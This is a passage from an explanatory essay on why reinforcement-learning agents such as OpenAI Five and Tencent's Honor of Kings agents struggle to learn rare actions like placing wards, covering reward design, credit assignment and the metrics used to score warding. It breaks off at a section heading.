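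OpenAI's agents could play this many matches, though no human team could. In 2018 they played about 180 years of Dota 2 against themselves every day, or roughly 2.1 million matches of average length. At that rate, the first experiment would take less than an hour and the second less than four hours. One set of matches could also test many wards at once if each ward were chosen at random.

During training, the agent has to learn where and when to place a ward, and against which opponents, so its evidence is spread across many situations. The value of a ward also shifts because the agent's policy and its opponents' policies keep changing.

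Measuring an outcome that occurs sooner after the ward is placed takes far fewer matches. Suppose the ward lowers the chance that the core dies in the next few minutes from 20% to 10%. An experimenter who counts these deaths needs only about 200 matches in each half, compared with 39,000 when counting wins. This is a strong argument for rewarding intermediate events, but the smaller sample is only useful if fewer deaths lead to more wins.

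McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked with OpenAI's Dota team on *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, which proposes a way to measure this kind of noise for training as a whole. Each update estimates the best direction from a batch of data. Their measure, the gradient noise scale, is in its simplest version the total variance of the estimates from single examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The signal and the noise are equal when the batch is about this size. Updates from smaller batches are mostly noise, and much larger batches waste computation.

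McCandlish and colleagues expected the noise scale to be larger in complicated reinforcement-learning tasks, partly because credit assignment adds variance. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents on batches of more than a million time steps, compared with thousands or tens of thousands of examples for image recognition. Five heroes act at each time step, so a million steps contain about five million decisions. If a team placed every ward it received, about 1,100 of those decisions would place a ward.

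The noise scale averages over the whole network, so a batch that gives a clear signal about fighting may still be much too small to give one about warding. McCandlish and colleagues point out that many noisy updates in a row average out and still move the network in the right direction, so the warding signal isn't necessarily lost. But this takes longer, and the agent may stop planting wards before the updates average out.

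### When an action starts out badly

Ten wards in a match make up 0.05% of a support player's 20,000 decisions. An agent can learn a rare action if the action is good from the start, but an untrained agent's wards are mostly bad.

Suppose that 19 of every 20 early wards go to useless places and reduce the reward by 0.1 each through lost time, while the twentieth increases it by 1. The average effect is (19 × −0.1 + 1) / 20 = −0.045, so training tends to make planting a ward less likely. In principle, the network could learn to plant only the useful wards, but early in training it can't distinguish the situations well. It therefore plants fewer wards everywhere, including where one would help.

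The decline also slows any recovery. In the simplest kind of policy, each action has one adjustable score, and the scores determine the probabilities. The average update to an action's score is its probability multiplied by its advantage, π(a) × A(a), because the agent learns about the action only when it tries it. Suppose the cores later learn to respond to what they see, and wards become useful. At a constant advantage, the probability of placing a ward takes about 100 times as long to rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. These figures don't apply exactly to real networks, which share weights between actions and adjust their step sizes, but the agent still gets little evidence about an action it rarely tries.

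OpenAI had this problem when it let the agent make decisions that scripts had made before. Berner and colleagues report that the agent might quickly learn never to take a new action, and so never find the few circumstances in which it helped. The agent could also fail to learn, or even unlearn, other parts of the game that depended on using the action well. For wards, one such part would be the core's habit of staying in a warded area.

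One of these actions was buyback, which lets a dead player pay gold to return at once. When OpenAI gave the agent control of buyback in every match, the agent used it worse than the script had and began to adapt its whole strategy to matches in which everybody misused it. OpenAI had more success introducing such changes in a few matches and slowly increasing the share. OpenAI also gave the network a separate output for choosing where to place a ward, so that common actions would not overwhelm the rare one during training.

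Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, posed a similar problem. Early in training he killed any hero who came near, and by the time the agents were strong enough to beat him, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore gave him a random amount of health in each training match, from almost none to the full amount, so that even weak agents sometimes won. This method is harder to apply to wards. A designer could make wards free to place or let them reveal more of the map, but a team that ignores what it sees would still gain nothing.

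A more general remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra training term that favours policies that act more randomly. OpenAI's default setting worked best in early training. Agents learned more slowly without the bonus, and a much larger one made them act too randomly to play well. The bonus helps keep agents from abandoning actions too soon, but random choices still seldom produce a good ward.

### OpenAI's horizon experiment

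OpenAI's results suggested that agents can learn despite delays of several minutes without fundamentally new methods. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected to need such methods, for example agents that plan at several levels. In its 2018 post, OpenAI cites the fact that its agents gave up gold they could have collected immediately to group together and attack towers.

Berner and colleagues later tested long delays more directly. They took a skilled agent they had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with several horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. They chose a skilled agent because they expected only agents that already played well to plan far ahead. They then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains became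 smaller. They concluded that their method could assign credit accurately over such periods.

This is good evidence that delay alone does not prevent the method from working. Berner and colleagues list λ = 0.95 for all their main runs. If the horizon experiment also used this value, the improvement must have come through the value function, which carried some information back over several minutes.

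A win rate combines the effects of everything an agent does. It could rise because the agent makes better decisions about towers, gold or when to fight, which are common and have large, visible effects, even if the agent learns nothing about wards. Placing a ward is a rare decision, and its effect is smaller and depends on what a teammate does later.

The longest horizons also may not have mattered much. OpenAI Five ended its training with a horizon of 840 seconds. Rerun's horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won more than 98% of its matches against the final version of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues say the increase from 360 to 840 seconds turned out not to be important.

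A more direct test for wards would be to delete a standing ward from the network's inputs in positions from recorded matches and measure how much the predicted value falls. If the predicted value stayed the same, the support would get almost no credit for placing the ward at λ = 0.95, however long the horizon.

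## What the agents for Dota 2 and Honor of Kings were rewarded for

A value function predicts the rewards its designers chose. Berner and colleagues publish the full list of rewards for OpenAI Five, and it has no entry for placing a ward or seeing more of the map. The agent could therefore learn the value of a ward only if the ward led to something on the list, such as more gold, a destroyed tower or a core who stayed alive.

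### The list

OpenAI's aim was to beat professional players, but it gave its agents a shaped reward, which adds terms for intermediate events to speed up learning. Members of the team wrote the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2, choosing results that players generally agree are good. They later made only small changes, when Valve updated the game. These are the main entries:

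| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience, per unit | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Landing the last hit on a creature | −0.16 | The hero who lands it |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero |
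| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Picking up the Aegis | 5 | Every hero |
| Being outside the assigned lane, per second | −0.15 | The hero who strays |

OpenAI penalized kills and last hits because both also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and it thought the total reward was too high without a deduction. For a kill that earns 300 gold, the agent gets 1.8 for the gold minus 0.6 for the kill, which leaves 1.2, plus a reward for the experience. Berner and colleagues put the total for a last hit at about 0.4.

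Destroying all three towers in a lane brought each hero a total reward of 9.75, nearly twice the reward for winning. OpenAI gave two thirds of a building's reward gradually, as the building lost health, so heroes got feedback during the attack as well as at the end.

In 2018 OpenAI said the reward consisted mostly of measures that human players use to judge how they are doing, including assists, which a player gets for helping with a kill. The final list of rewards doesn't include assists, though a support would probably earn more from them than from kills.

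The lane penalty may even have discouraged warding. OpenAI introduced it because all five agents had started to group up in a single lane, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the gold in the other lanes. In training matches, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalised it for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. Twenty seconds away reduced the reward by 3, which was more than the reward for an outer tower. Berner and colleagues don't specify whether entering the jungle between the lanes counted as leaving. If it did, an early trip to plant a ward there brought a large penalty. A later experiment suggested that the lane assignments had brought little benefit.

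### Opponents and the clock

OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's reward. The agents trained mostly against copies of themselves, and OpenAI did this to keep the two teams from finding situations that were good for both, such as leaving each other alone to collect gold.

This subtraction gives some wards a value they wouldn't otherwise have. Suppose a ward reveals an enemy core collecting gold alone, and the team chases him off before he can earn another 500 gold. The team gains nothing directly, but the opponents miss out on 500 × 0.006 = 3 in reward, an average of 0.6 per hero, so the reward for every hero on the team is 0.6 higher than if the core had stayed. The subtraction also adds noise, because the opponents earn much of their reward in the fog, where the team's value function has no information to predict it.

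OpenAI also scaled every reward except the one for winning according to the time T since the match began:

scaled reward = reward × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

Heroes become much stronger during a match and earn far more gold per minute towards the end, so without the scaling, the agents would have learned mainly from the late game. At minute 40 the scaling factor is about 0.13, so destroying a barracks gives a reward of 0.78 instead of 6, while winning still gives 5.

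The scaling roughly offsets the growth in gold income, but it acts as a second discount on events whose raw reward stays the same. The penalty for a death falls from 0.60 at minute 10 to 0.51 at minute 13. A ward planted at minute 10 to prevent a death at minute 13 therefore loses about 14% of its value to the scaling, on top of the ordinary discounting.

### Team spirit

A support who places a ward usually helps somebody else. OpenAI controlled how much of a teammate's reward he shared through a number it called team spirit, τ, between 0 and 1. If hero i earns ρᵢ himself and the average over the five heroes is ρ̄, he receives

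rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero receives only his own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same.

Take the ward from the earlier example, which saves a core who would otherwise die in one match out of five. Suppose the support misses one last hit to plant it, and that a death would bring the opponents 1.5 in total. Before discounting and time scaling, the support's rewards are:

| Team spirit τ | Cost of missing the last hit | Average gain from the ward |
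|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Even a completely selfish support gains 0.06 from the ward, because a death raises the opponents' average reward by 0.3 and OpenAI subtracts that average from each player's reward. Team spirit (τ) also makes the support share the core's own loss from a death. It has a larger effect here by spreading the reward lost from the missed last hit across the whole team. Overall, the ward increases the support's reward only if τ is above about 0.94.

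The three-minute delay makes the ward less attractive. With the time scaling, the 0.10 in the last row shrinks to about 0.03 at a horizon of 180 seconds, and to about 0.07 at the 840-second horizon that OpenAI Five ended with, still slightly less than the last hit. The agents' incentive to ward could therefore be small and could depend on training settings unrelated to vision. Warding may still have been a good choice for them, because a real ward may help several times in six minutes and a support often has no last hit to give up.

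OpenAI Five's team spirit (τ) rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. Berner and colleagues wanted the agents to end up working for the team, but found that sharing less reward at first gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions. In small experiments, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very beginning, and agents with τ = 0.5 did better somewhat later. This makes early training a bad time to discover wards, because the support gets little of the benefit while the agents are still forming their habits.

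Complete sharing doesn't seem to have been necessary for strong play. Rerun never went above a team spirit of 0.8, and it still beat OpenAI Five almost every time.

### How wards came into the project

In June 2018, OpenAI Five played without wards. In a post that month, OpenAI listed wards and the neutral creature Roshan among the parts of Dota 2 it had not yet integrated. It called both central to professional play and promised to add them as soon as possible.

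The training run that produced the final OpenAI Five began on 30 June. Berner and colleagues list the major changes they made during the run, including new actions, and placing wards isn't among them, so the agents could probably place wards from the start. They almost certainly could by late August. In *The International 2018* (2018), a report on two defeats by top players at the game's annual championship, OpenAI announced that it had removed its last major restriction on normal play, which concerned couriers, the units that carry items to heroes. The report doesn't mention wards, but OpenAI could hardly have made this claim while still excluding something it considered central.

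A script bought all items for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, including wards. It assigned ward buying using a prediction of how each hero would rank in wealth within the team at the end of the match. OpenAI based the script on human play, in which the heroes who will end up poorest usually buy the wards. The script removed part of the exploration problem, since a hero could carry a ward without the agent having learned to buy one. But it also meant that the agents couldn't choose to buy more wards when a match required more vision.

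Another rule in the script may have limited the supply of wards. The script kept a fixed set of consumable items, such as healing items, in stock, replaced each one after use, and stopped buying them after a certain time in the match. Berner and colleagues don't specify whether this rule covered wards. If it did, a hero who never placed his ward would not have received another, and the team would have had no new wards late in the match.

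The network chose where to plant wards from a nine-by-nine grid around the hero, using a separate output that kept common actions from overwhelming this rare one.

The separate output protects only the last step, though. To place a ward deep in the enemy jungle, a hero first has to walk there, using the same movement outputs he uses for everything else. The training signal for those steps still competes with the signal from all his other walking.

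### Why wards had no reward

Berner and colleagues don't explain why the list has no entry for wards, so any explanation is a guess. OpenAI may have written the list before its agents could use wards and seen no reason to change it later. But in June 2018 the agents couldn't fight Roshan either, and the final list gives every hero 5 for picking up the Aegis, an item Roshan drops that revives its holder once. OpenAI either planned ahead for Roshan or added the entry later, and it could have done the same for wards.

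OpenAI may have rewarded gaining the Aegis but not placing a ward because a team with the Aegis is nearly always better off, while a ward may be useless or very useful depending on where it stands. OpenAI rewarded results that players generally agree are good, and rewarding only good wards would have required a way to judge them. It may also have expected the agents to discover wards through their effect on gold and deaths, or never have needed a special reward, since its original choices worked well enough to beat the world champions.

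### How well OpenAI Five used wards

There is little evidence of how well the Dota 2 agents placed wards. Berner and colleagues report no count of wards placed, no rating of the positions and no experiment without wards. They say the agents used up their resources more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity, but they don't mention wards there. The agents won both matches against the world champions and 99.4% of more than 7,000 public matches, but a team that fights extremely well might do that with mediocre wards.

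Invisible heroes would be a good test, because a team needs sentry wards or other special items to see them. OpenAI's exhibition matches in early June 2018 excluded invisibility. The records for August do not list this restriction, so OpenAI had probably lifted it. A script bought the items, so the network could not respond to an invisible opponent by buying more detection.

The only other clue to how the agents handled invisible heroes concerns Riki, who spends much of the match invisible. The world champions picked him in the first match of the final, and OpenAI's win predictor rated him the best pick available. Berner and colleagues note that people and OpenAI Five play Riki very differently. The predictor had learned from matches in which OpenAI's agents controlled him, so its estimate didn't measure how dangerous he would be if a professional played him. This isn't enough to conclude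 that the agents handled invisible heroes badly.

### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI also tried rewarding agents only for the result of the match. Its first experiment used a version of the game with one hero on each side. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than with a shaped reward, and its progress slowed for a while in the middle of training. It reached the level of semi-professional players, with a score of 70 on TrueSkill, a system that rates players from their match results. OpenAI's best agent for this version, which had a shaped reward, scored 90.

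Berner and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a small scale with full teams. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour so that the result of a match would still count near its beginning. For a ward planted at minute 10, a win at minute 45 then keeps about 56% of its weight, compared with 0.001% at 180 seconds. The agents reached a TrueSkill of 155. On this scale random play scores 0, a scripted agent about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions 254. (The scores for the one-hero game are on a different scale.)

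Berner and colleagues were surprised that a reward given once per match had taught five heroes to beat a scripted opponent consistently. People who distrust shaped rewards can cite this result, and the semi-professional level of the earlier agent, as evidence that designers don't have to decide in advance what good play looks like. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, slow learning may be acceptable if it avoids designers' mistakes.

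The same experiments can also be used to defend shaped rewards. Rerun needed two months of training with the shaped reward. If learning from wins alone were ten times slower at that scale too, it would have taken 20 months. Berner and colleagues call the additional rewards important for successful training. Neither experiment shows whether agents trained on wins alone would eventually have caught up. The experiment with full teams changed the horizon as well as the reward, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone.

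The full-team agents played less effectively early in the match but learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Trouble assigning credit over long delays could explain this pattern, since the late fights come shortly before the win. This matters for wards because a ward placed at minute 10 falls in the part of the match the agents had learned least well.

### When reward and winning came apart

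For some time, a bug in OpenAI's code gave agents a large negative reward for reaching level 25, even though gaining levels makes heroes stronger and helps a team win. The agents still defeated amateur teams, and OpenAI noticed the bug only afterwards. The agents' four exhibition matches in early June 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, so heroes may seldom have reached level 25. A serious error in the reward can therefore go unnoticed if it affects only rare situations. An error in how the reward treats wards, which are also rare, might be just as hard to spot from match results.

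A member of the team found a second case by accident while investigating a failed change to the network. With 128 of its learned parameters replaced by zeros, the network won about 55% of its matches against the original. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, and Berner and colleagues don't know why zero was a good value for them. When they shifted the parameters in random directions instead, the network always played worse.

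They believe that training had failed to produce this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the agents won more often. The weights make this plausible. Each hero gets 5 for a win and, once the opponents' reward is subtracted, −5 for a loss, a difference of 10. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% therefore adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the expected reward per match before discounting. That equals the reward for 83 gold in the first minute, so a slight drop in gold income could cancel it.

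The earlier estimate of how many matches it takes to detect a ward's effect assumed that one ward raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. Here the improvement was five percentage points, and the agents hadn't found it after months of training. This is only one case, and a strange one, but it suggests that the reward for winning did little to correct the agents when an improvement hardly affected the other rewards. If so, they had to learn about wards almost entirely from the rewards for things like gold, deaths and towers.

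### Teaching a rare action without rewarding it

Agents sometimes learn a useful habit that nobody rewards directly. One example is creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of his own team's creatures to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creatures closer to his tower. OpenAI first taught this to its one-hero agent with a special reward. Later, a team member left an agent for two-hero teams training while he was on holiday, and it learned to block without any such reward.

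This is encouraging for wards, though creep blocking is easier to discover. A hero can practise it alone at the start of every match, and the benefit comes when the creatures meet, whether or not a teammate notices anything. A ward placed at minute 10 gives an agent much less consistent feedback.

OpenAI had to help its agents more with Roshan. The reward for taking the Aegis, which he drops, was as large as the reward for winning the match, but agents that never went near Roshan never received it. OpenAI randomised his health in training matches, which made the reward easier to reach without changing it.

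The equivalent for wards might be to start some training matches with wards already in useful places. Cores could then practise using the vision from wards before any support had learned to place them, and the value function would be trained on more positions with good wards. OpenAI varied the heroes' starting gold, level and speed in a similar way, but doesn't report trying this with wards.

### Tencent's agents for Honor of Kings

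Dota 2, League of Legends and Honor of Kings are multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) games. Researchers at Tencent, which publishes Honor of Kings, have trained agents for both its one-against-one version and the full game with teams of five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the agents for the full game. They could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17, and won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams.

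Tencent's list of rewards resembles OpenAI's in most respects. Agents gain 0.005 per unit of gold and 2.5 for destroying the enemy's home base, and lose 1 for dying. They gain 1 for each kill or assist, whereas OpenAI deducted 0.6 for a kill.

Unlike OpenAI, Tencent also rewarded vision. The item "expose invisible enemy" rewards an agent for getting sight of enemy heroes. Its weight appears to be 0.3, which equals the reward for 60 gold. The agents have no separate action for placing a ward, but heroes in Honor of Kings can hide in bushes, and this reward gives an agent a reason to find them. The agent receives it when the enemy comes into view, without having to wait for a kill. The reward is the same whether or not anyone acts on the information, so it rewards knowledge rather than better decisions. Tencent's researchers report no experiment without this item, so its effect on the agents'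 play is unknown.

Tencent also changed how the agents predict rewards. OpenAI Five had a single value function for everything. Tencent's network makes five predictions, for gathering resources, for kills and related events, for damage, for attacks on buildings, and for winning. A weighted sum gives the total:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄ + w₅V₅

During training, each prediction Vₖ has its own error, the squared difference between Vₖ and the actual return from that group of rewards. Separate errors could make small effects like a ward's easier to learn. In the earlier example, taking the ward into account reduced the value function's total error by only about 0.06%, because returns varied so much for other reasons. If a separate prediction covered only deaths, and the returns from deaths had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, accounting for the same ward would reduce that prediction's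 error by about 0.5%, so the ward's effect should be easier to learn.

During training, the value function also receives the positions of enemy heroes and creatures hidden by the fog. The policy receives only what a player could see, so the agents don't use hidden information when they play. When an attacker is on his way to the core at minute 12, the value function can already predict that the core will probably die without a ward and probably escape with one. The ward therefore changes the prediction before the attacker comes into view. A value function limited to what the team sees would have to average over all the places where the enemy might be.

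In Tencent's experiments, both the separate predictions and the hidden information made the agents stronger than agents trained with a value function like OpenAI Five's. The experiments measured overall playing strength, so they don't show whether the agents got better at scouting. AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, also used hidden information in its value function, and Berner and colleagues call the idea promising for Dota 2.

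The agents for the one-against-one game have no teammates, so they avoid the problem of sharing credit. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose this version to study how precisely an agent can control a single hero. They also changed PPO, the training method OpenAI used, in a way that might matter for rare actions.

PPO divides the probability of an action under the current policy by its probability when the agent took it. If the action has become much more likely since then and has a negative advantage, ordinary PPO doesn't limit how strongly the result counts against it. This ratio can easily become large for rare actions. If the probability of planting a ward has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an unlucky ward with an advantage of −0.1 counts ten times over, as −1. Ye and colleagues add a limit. With the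 value that Tencent later used for the full game, the ward would count as −0.3 instead of −1, and a result beyond the limit no longer changes the policy at all. They introduced the limit to keep training stable when the data comes from many different versions of the policy, and didn't test it on rare actions. It might still make a few bad wards less likely to discourage an agent from placing more.

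### Grok and League of Legends

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). He meant T1, the reigning world champions, who replied that they were ready. As of April 2026, nobody had confirmed a date (International Business Times, *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*).

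xAI had apparently been working on the game for some time. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed because Elon Musk wanted it to* passes on a claim by unnamed sources that the company set up a "war room", a group of employees who work on one problem for months, to teach Grok to play League of Legends. None of these reports describes a reward, so it is unclear whether xAI rewards wins, intermediate events or anything to do with vision, or whether it uses reinforcement learning for the game at all.

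Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that, under the conditions Musk announced, Grok would have to watch the game through a camera, with reaction time and click rate limited to human levels. OpenAI Five received everything its team could see at every step. Watching a screen would change how an agent uses wards, because a player sees most of the map only as a small overview and has to look away from his hero to check it. If Grok doesn't look at the overview when an enemy walks past a ward, the ward doesn't help it, just as it didn't help the core who stayed no matter what.

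Musk also said that Grok would learn the game by reading and experimenting. Written guides recommend wards and explain where to put them, so a model that has read them might place sensible wards from its first match. It would still have to find out from its own matches which wards had helped.

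## Scores that try to measure good warding

Rewarding good warding requires a score that rises when a team wards better. OpenAI's rewards included no such score, but a game company and several groups of researchers have tried to build one, mostly to help players, coaches and commentators judge warding after a match.

### Counting wards

The simplest score is the number of wards a player places or destroys, which many games show at the end of a match. *Analysis of player's in-game performance vs rating* (2013) gives some support for this score, reporting that higher-ranked players generally place more wards in Heroes of Newerth, a game similar to Dota 2. But better players also do most other things better, so this doesn't show that a player would improve by placing more. *Dispersing the fog of war*, a short guide to measuring vision, points out that these counts measure quantity, not quality.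 A support who places all his wards at his own feet gets the same count as one who places them on the enemy's route to his core.

### Riot's Vision Score

Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, introduced a more elaborate statistic, Vision Score, in April 2017. Riot GMang (2017) explains in *Vision Score Details* that a player gets about one point for every minute that one of their wards stands. A player who helps destroy an enemy ward gets a point for every minute it had left. Other abilities that reveal part of the map earn smaller amounts, with a bonus if they expose an unseen enemy or an important monster. A score of 121 therefore represents roughly two hours of ward time, counting both the time the player's own wards stood and the time removed from enemy wards.

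Riot reduces the points for a standing ward in several situations:

| Situation | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The ward has seen nothing of interest lately | None for 60 seconds, rising to 50% at 120 seconds |
| Other friendly sources of vision are nearby | 25% for one source, up to 75% for three or more |
| The ward is close to the player's own base | Rising to about 50% at the base walls |
| The ward is inside the base or right next to a friendly building | 100% |

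The reductions are multiplied together. Suppose a ward stands for three minutes next to one other friendly ward and reveals no enemies. It earns 0.75 points in the first minute, about 0.56 in the second and about 0.38 in the third. The total is about 1.7 points, compared with 3 without the reductions.

Vision Score halves the points for a long spell in which a ward sees nothing, even though such spells can be valuable. In the earlier example of the core at the edge of the fog, a core who used to retreat gained only from the quiet minutes. The score also halves the points for a ward that keeps opponents away because they suspect it is there.

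Riot GMang writes that the score mainly measures "potentially useful" vision, and that how useful it turned out to be is secondary. Riot considered vision too ambiguous and indirect for a computer to replace players' own analysis. It wanted a statistic like damage dealt, which players can interpret alongside everything else they know about a match.

The raw score also depends on match length and the player's role. Supports tend to have the highest scores in long matches, while junglers, who roam between the lanes, often lead in short ones. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026), which uses playing habits to detect misused accounts, therefore divides Vision Score by match length and compares players only with others in the same position.

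### Scoring a single ward

Vision Score gives each player one total, so it can't show which wards were good. In *WARDS*, Pedrassoli Chitayat, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2020) developed a score for individual wards in Dota 2. They interviewed eight players who had reached Immortal, the game's highest rank, and had played an average of about 6,500 matches. They asked the players how they judge wards, without suggesting any features, and built the score from the answers that came up often.

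Some of the features are known as soon as a player plants the ward. A ward scores more if trees and cliffs block little of its view, and if it covers a place where power-ups appear. It scores less if it overlaps with the team's other wards. The penalty is

P = Oᵤ / (c − Oₜ)

where Oᵤ is the overlapping area, Oₜ the longest time for which the wards overlap, and c the longest time a ward can last. The penalty is small if the older ward is about to expire, because the players described replacing an old ward shortly before it runs out as a common strategy. (As printed, the formula fails if a team plants two overlapping wards at the same moment, since it then divides by zero.) Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues combine these features into an "optimality" score, O, between 0 and 2.

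The other features become known only while the ward stands. They are the number of minutes it lasts (T), the number of times it detects an enemy hero (D_c), the number of important new items it reveals (D_i), the number of times it reveals that an enemy has gained a level (D_l), and the number of kills that follow (K). The full score is

W = K × (T + D_c + D_i + D_l) × O

For example, a ward might have an optimality of 1.5, last six minutes, detect enemies four times, and reveal one important item and one new level. Before kills are counted, its score is (6 + 4 + 1 + 1) × 1.5 = 18. One kill leaves the score at 18, and three kills raise it to 54.

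A kill counts if the enemy dies within a set distance of the ward and within 45 seconds of being detected, about how long a hero takes to cross the map. The paper gives the maximum distance as 32,000 units but describes it as twice the ward's range of 1,600, so the correct figure is probably 3,200. The formula doesn't check whether anyone used the ward's information, so the ward gets credit even if the team was about to kill the enemy anyway.

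Read literally, the formula gives 0 to every ward that leads to no kill. The lowest score in the results is 0.14, so the program presumably treated such wards differently. Even so, a ward earns nothing for preventing a death. If it reveals an attacker and the core escapes, it gets some credit for the detection, but a ward that leads to an ambush has its whole score multiplied. The interviewed players, however, valued seeing an enemy's new items and levels partly because it could save a teammate.

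*Applying and Visualising Complex Models in Esport Broadcast Coverage* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of this gap from the live broadcast of a British Dota 2 tournament final in 2021, where commentators used the score. After each match, a program picked out the highest-scoring ward and converted its score to a percentage. The lowest was 56%, for a ward that one commentator credited with stopping about three enemy attacks on a lane. The highest was 99%, for a ward that detected four heroes shortly before they died. A commentator explained that score by saying that one opponent had been dying repeatedly throughout the early game. Five matches can't settle how well the score works, but between these two wards it favoured the one that detected heroes before they died over the one credited with preventing attacks.

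The score is also delayed, because most of its features depend on what happens after planting. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a ward's final score from the state of the match when the player plants it. They used 72,913 wards from professional matches, and the network's predictions were within 4.8 points of the true score 63.3% of the time. Random guesses weighted towards the average score came that close 9.2% of the time. This is a weak comparison, because a few wards have very high scores (up to 1,560), which pull the average well above a typical ward's score. Always guessing the most common score would have been a harder baseline to beat.

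Such a prediction could give an agent feedback as soon as it places a ward. But it would have the same faults as the score it predicts, including giving no credit for prevented deaths.

### What the percentages measure

Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues tested both scores against the results of real matches. League of Legends provides little data about individual wards, so they also rebuilt most of Vision Score for Dota 2.

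| Score | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Score, League of Legends | Winner of the match | 69% |
| Vision Score, rebuilt for Dota 2 | Winner of the match | 68.3% |
| WARDS | Winner of the match | 69.3% |
| Vision Score, rebuilt for Dota 2 | Team's wealth over the next five minutes | 64% |
| WARDS | Team's wealth over the next five minutes | 73% |

They call the first three figures a "relationship" and the last two a "correlation", without defining either term. All five come from logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so they are probably percentages of correct predictions. If so, a team's total score predicts the winner about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

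The first three figures are practically the same. The League of Legends test used 1,000 matches and the first Dota 2 test used 2,000, so the margins of error are about three and two percentage points. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues accept that WARDS is not significantly better than Vision Score at picking winners. They also take the similarity between 69% and 68.3% as evidence that their Dota 2 version of Vision Score works like the original. This evidence is weak, because WARDS, which they designed to be different, got almost the same figure.

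The comparison with wealth is more informative. They added up the scores of the wards standing at a given moment and compared the total with the team's wealth over the next five minutes. They used only moments when the two teams were within 1,000 gold of each other, which removes many cases in which a team wards well because it is already far ahead. WARDS did better here, with 73% against 64%.

But WARDS includes kills, and Vision Score doesn't. A team that has just killed two opponents may still be level on gold, yet it can collect more over the next few minutes while those opponents are dead. WARDS could predict this gain from the recent kills, even if wards had nothing to do with the fights. A fairer test would compare WARDS with a simple count of recent kills.

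The same problem affects another of their results. They looked for moments when a team's total WARDS score rose by at least 50. In professional matches, the team's wealth then grew by more than 1,000 gold a minute for three minutes in 84% of these cases, compared with 68% for similar jumps in Vision Score. An average professional ward scores only 32 in its lifetime, so a jump of 50 will often involve several kills. They also don't report how often a team's wealth grows this fast at other times. It may be common, since five heroes need only 200 gold a minute each to reach 1,000.

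### Winning teams can ward better

Even a score that predicted every winner might not measure the effect of warding, because being ahead or behind can itself change a team's score. A losing team mostly wards near its own base, where Vision Score gives fewer points, so it can get a lower score even if it makes better use of what it sees. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues point out this bias and add that scoring only at the end of the match makes it worse.

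This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both of the things being compared. Suppose that wards have no effect at all. In each match one team is ahead at the halfway point, and it goes on to win 80% of the time. Because it controls more of the map, it also gets the higher Vision Score 80% of the time, whether or not it goes on to win. The team with the higher score then wins

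0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of all matches. These numbers are invented, but they show that useless wards could produce a figure like the ones in the table. An analyst who looked only at the teams that were ahead would find that they won 80% of the time with the higher score and 80% of the time with the lower one.

The state of a professional Dota 2 match can affect how often each team sees the other's heroes. In *Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics*, Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recorded all 144 matches of The International 2025 from both teams' points of view and measured how often each team's heroes were visible to the opponents. Winners and losers were about equally visible early on, but after roughly 20 minutes the winners became more visible. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a team with more resources can occupy contested ground, while its opponents have to play from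 safer or hidden positions.

Late in a match, the losing team tends to see more of its opponents than they see of it. A score that counted visible enemies would therefore favour the losers and partly measure who is ahead. Vision Score also partly measures who is ahead, because its rule about wards near the base favours the winners.

Other end-of-match statistics have the same weakness. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) tries to predict matches from teams' earlier results. Adding the final differences in gold, kills and towers from those earlier matches made the predictions worse than using wins and losses alone. According to the paper, these differences all measure nearly the same thing, how dominant the winner was, which the result already reflects. A team's final Vision Score may partly measure this dominance too.

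### When wards drop out of the ranking

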